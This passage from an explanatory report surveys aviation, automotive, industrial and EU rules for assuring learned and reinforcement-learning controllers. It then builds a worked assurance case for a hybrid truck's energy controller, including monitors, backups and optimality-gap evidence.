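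For an energy controller, the daily or per-trip gap to the hindsight optimum could be one of these indicators. EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases.

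EASA's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). This issue also extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. EASA took comments until 12 August, and the document remains a proposal.

In reinforcement learning, the reward partly replaces a written requirement. For the Ohio State truck, an engineer can trace the requirement to keep the battery above 15% to a penalty in the reward, but one agent broke this limit anyway. An assessor therefore has to check that the reward expresses the requirement and, separately, that the trained controller meets it. The assessor also has to check the simulator, because it supplies the training data. If the simulated engine reaches full power instantly, the agent may learn to wait too long before using it.

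EASA's September paper and its announcement of Issue 03 contain no specific criteria for rewards or simulators, and neither mentions comparisons with an optimum. Under the definition of learning assurance, such a comparison can count as evidence if the applicant has made closeness to the optimum a requirement. For example, a manufacturer could require fuel use within 5% of the dynamic programming result and use the measured gaps to show that the controller meets this requirement. Those gaps in fuel use would not support a requirement about battery charge.

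### An industry standard without reinforcement learning

Manufacturers and regulators have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

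The first issue of the standard will cover only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to level C. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

If these rules applied to cars, they would allow the imitation network from LearningEMS, because it learned from solutions computed by dynamic programming. They would exclude the agents trained by reinforcement learning, although their performance dropped less on unfamiliar roads. Excluding reinforcement learning makes sense as caution about a less familiar training method, but a controller the rules allow isn't necessarily better than one they exclude.

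The FAA started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Its first case was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. As with the collision-avoidance tables, a small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company documented the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance.

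The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for several measurable properties of a trained network. One is precision, which is how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data. If those expected outputs come from an optimal algorithm, a comparison with the optimum is direct evidence of precision. A good precision score does not establish the other properties, which include the expected error on new data, the sensitivity to small input changes, and the network's behaviour outside its operating domain.

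ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with a monitor and a backup. The monitor, the switch and the backup have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard requires, while the learned controller can have less. The standard suits reinforcement learning better than ED-324 does because the evidence doesn't depend on how the controller was trained. A regulator still has to accept the design for the aircraft.

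### Road vehicles and industrial control

Two voluntary standards cover different kinds of road vehicle hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the function itself is not good enough for the situation.

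Both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to the hybrid truck. ISO 26262 covers a generator that loses 40 kW because a part breaks. ISO 21448 covers an agent that chooses a poor engine setting at 394 kW because it never trained above 325 kW. Engineers applying that standard are expected to look for hazardous scenarios they have not thought of, so that fewer remain unknown.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends both standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, its data, verification, monitoring in operation and the argument that combines this evidence. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full standard. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the development cycle for an example.

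UL 4600 requires a structured safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics the argument must address but leaves the developer to set and defend most performance targets. It would apply to a driverless truck, but not to an energy controller in a truck with a human driver.

UN work on vehicle rules is at an earlier stage. The UK and Germany proposed an expert group on AI in March 2025. A UN document described by GlobalAutoRegs lists distribution shift, weak robustness and insufficient test coverage among the risks, and gives example practices for managing each.

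IEC 61508 is the basic standard in industrial control. It assigns each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of tolerated failure rates. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it from level 2 upwards.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which the UK nuclear regulator ONR includes in an overview of international standards, discusses AI in such systems more fully, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it, for instance by making that function act more often.

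This second case describes a learned controller with a backup. Suppose the backup fails once in 1,000 activations. If the controller needs it once a month, the backup would fail about once in 83 years. If a retrained controller needs it ten times a day, the backup would fail between three and four times a year. The controller's quality still affects safety, even with a verified backup. ISO and IEC have been drafting a follow-up, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements.

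### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not mention an optimum. A provider could therefore declare an optimality gap as one of its metrics but would have to justify the choice.

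Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, as the European Commission explained when it proposed changing the Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise text on 13 May. The change took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

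Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the existing laws for those sectors, and EASA's proposal is part of that work. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it could cover a learned grid controller that prevents dangerous overloads but may not cover one that only makes dispatch cheaper.

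| Document | Field | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Voluntary, accepted by EASA and the FAA |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation AI | Non-binding guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Aviation AI | Draft guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | Aviation AI | Draft specifications |
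| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation AI | Draft standard |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft with complex functions | Voluntary |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial control | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Report without requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | In drafting in 2025 |

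Calling a standard voluntary can understate its influence. A manufacturer may depart from DO-178C, but must then convince the regulator that another method is as good. Customers can also make a standard compulsory by writing it into a contract.

### An assurance argument for the hybrid truck

Several of these documents call for an assurance argument, which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building such arguments to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything.

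An assurance case for the Ohio State truck needs three claims: that the battery charge stays above 15%, that the motor receives the power the driver demands, and that fuel use is close to the optimum. The generator supplies up to 240 kW, the motor draws up to 400 kW, and the battery holds 324 kWh.

**Charge stays above its floor.** The evidence here concerns the backup that runs the generator at full power. The claim follows from four smaller ones:

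1. The charge reading is at most two percentage points too high.
2. The backup takes over when the reading falls to 21%, so the true charge is then at least 19%.
3. The generator delivers 240 kW for as long as the backup needs it.
4. Over any stretch of driving, demand exceeds what the generator can supply by no more than 12.8 kWh, or 3.95% of the battery's capacity.

The lowest possible charge is then 15.05%. Engineers can support the first claim with sensor calibration, the second with tests of the switch, the third with engine tests in heat, cold and thin air, and the fourth with the motor's limit and a map of the routes. At 400 kW the shortfall is 160 kW, so a single climb at full power may last at most 4.8 minutes.

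Writing the argument down shows that it ignores the time an engine takes to reach full power. If the engine takes ten seconds and, in the worst case, delivers no power until then, the battery has to supply another 0.67 kWh. The charge can then fall to 14.8%, so the backup has to take over slightly earlier. A test drive might not reveal this problem, because it might never combine the longest climb with the slowest engine start.

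**The motor receives the power demanded.** The battery makes up whatever the generator does not supply, so this claim depends on the battery's maximum power output. If a cold battery can deliver only 300 kW and the demand is 394 kW, the generator must supply at least 94 kW. A learned controller that left the engine idling would then make the claim false even at 60% charge, when the charge monitor would not intervene. The truck needs a second check that keeps the generator's output above this minimum, along with cold-weather tests of the battery's power.

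These two claims can also conflict. Limiting the motor to 240 kW at a charge of 15% would keep the charge above its floor on any climb, but the driver would no longer get the power demanded. The argument has to include a rule for which claim takes priority, and the operating domain has to exclude routes on which a sudden loss of speed would be dangerous.

Only the claim that fuel use is near-optimal needs the comparison with dynamic programming. Engineers would first define "near-optimal", for instance as average fuel use no more than 5% above the optimum over trips in the operating domain. They would then measure the gap on routes withheld from training, with the same final charge and reserve for both controllers. They should test the version of the controller that goes into the truck, with its backup switched on.

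The optimality score cannot support the first two claims, because a controller can improve its score by violating them. On the US06 drive, the optimum used about 28 gallons of fuel, and total demand was roughly 640 kWh. Suppose a controller would use 6% more fuel than the optimum if it met both claims. If it finishes one percentage point of charge lower than it should, it saves 3.2 kWh, or 0.2 gallons. If it also fails to deliver 2% of the energy demanded, it saves another 0.9 gallons. Together, these violations reduce its excess fuel use from 6% to about 2%.

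A careful evaluator would correct for the charge and the missing energy, bringing the gap back to about 6%. The corrected score would fairly measure fuel use, but not how low the charge fell during the drive or when the power was missing.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge stays above 15% | Verified backup, sensor calibration, limit on demand | A longer climb or a weak generator |
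| Demanded power is delivered | Battery power tests, minimum generator output | A battery colder than any tested |
| Fuel use is near-optimal | Gap to dynamic programming on withheld routes | New driving patterns or a wrong fuel model |

### Does a good process make a safe controller?

Engineers disagree about how much weight assurance should give to the development process. One argument for giving it weight is that test results do not reveal some errors. If recordings from the same trip end up in both the training and the test data, the score will be too high, and more tests of that kind will not reveal why. A rule requiring independent datasets can prevent this.

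Version records can also keep anyone from approving a controller based on a combination of results that no single version achieved. The abstract of the Ohio State study, for example, combines results from two different sets of agents. The record-keeping that EASA expects would tie each result to one identified version.

SAE International and EUROCAE also say that the process, the cap on criticality and the ban on online learning are meant to limit unintended behaviour. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions, and that learned systems should meet the same standards as any other.

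The case against relying on process is that a company can follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous flaw. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts more emphasis on how developers build a system than on evaluating the system they deploy. For example, complete training records for the collision-avoidance networks would not have revealed the encounters in which the networks turned an aircraft into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran found these encounters by analysing the networks themselves.

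DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software developed to a given level, and testing cannot establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours for either conventional software or a neural network. But engineers can read conventional code and have decades of experience with its development process. They can do much less to check whether the development process worked for a network, so they need stronger evidence about the trained network itself.

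The two positions differ less in practice than in principle. EASA's objectives include measuring the trained network's performance and robustness, and the FAA examines training data as well as results. It is reasonable to use the process to show that the tests can be trusted, and proofs, monitors and backups to limit the consequences if the network is wrong.

Assurance arguments can combine both kinds of evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues do this in a report for the FAA on a system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. They use the Overarching Properties, an alternative to fixed lists of development steps. Applicants argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system carries it out, and that anything else it does is harmless.

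The last of these is the hardest to show for a network, since nobody can list everything it does. An argument also depends on premises that may stop being true after approval. If the truck's operator added a mountain route with a six-minute climb at full power, the truck would exceed the limit on demand. The battery could then fall below its floor, even though the network, the backup and the test records were unchanged. Someone therefore has to check each new route against the argument before the truck drives it.
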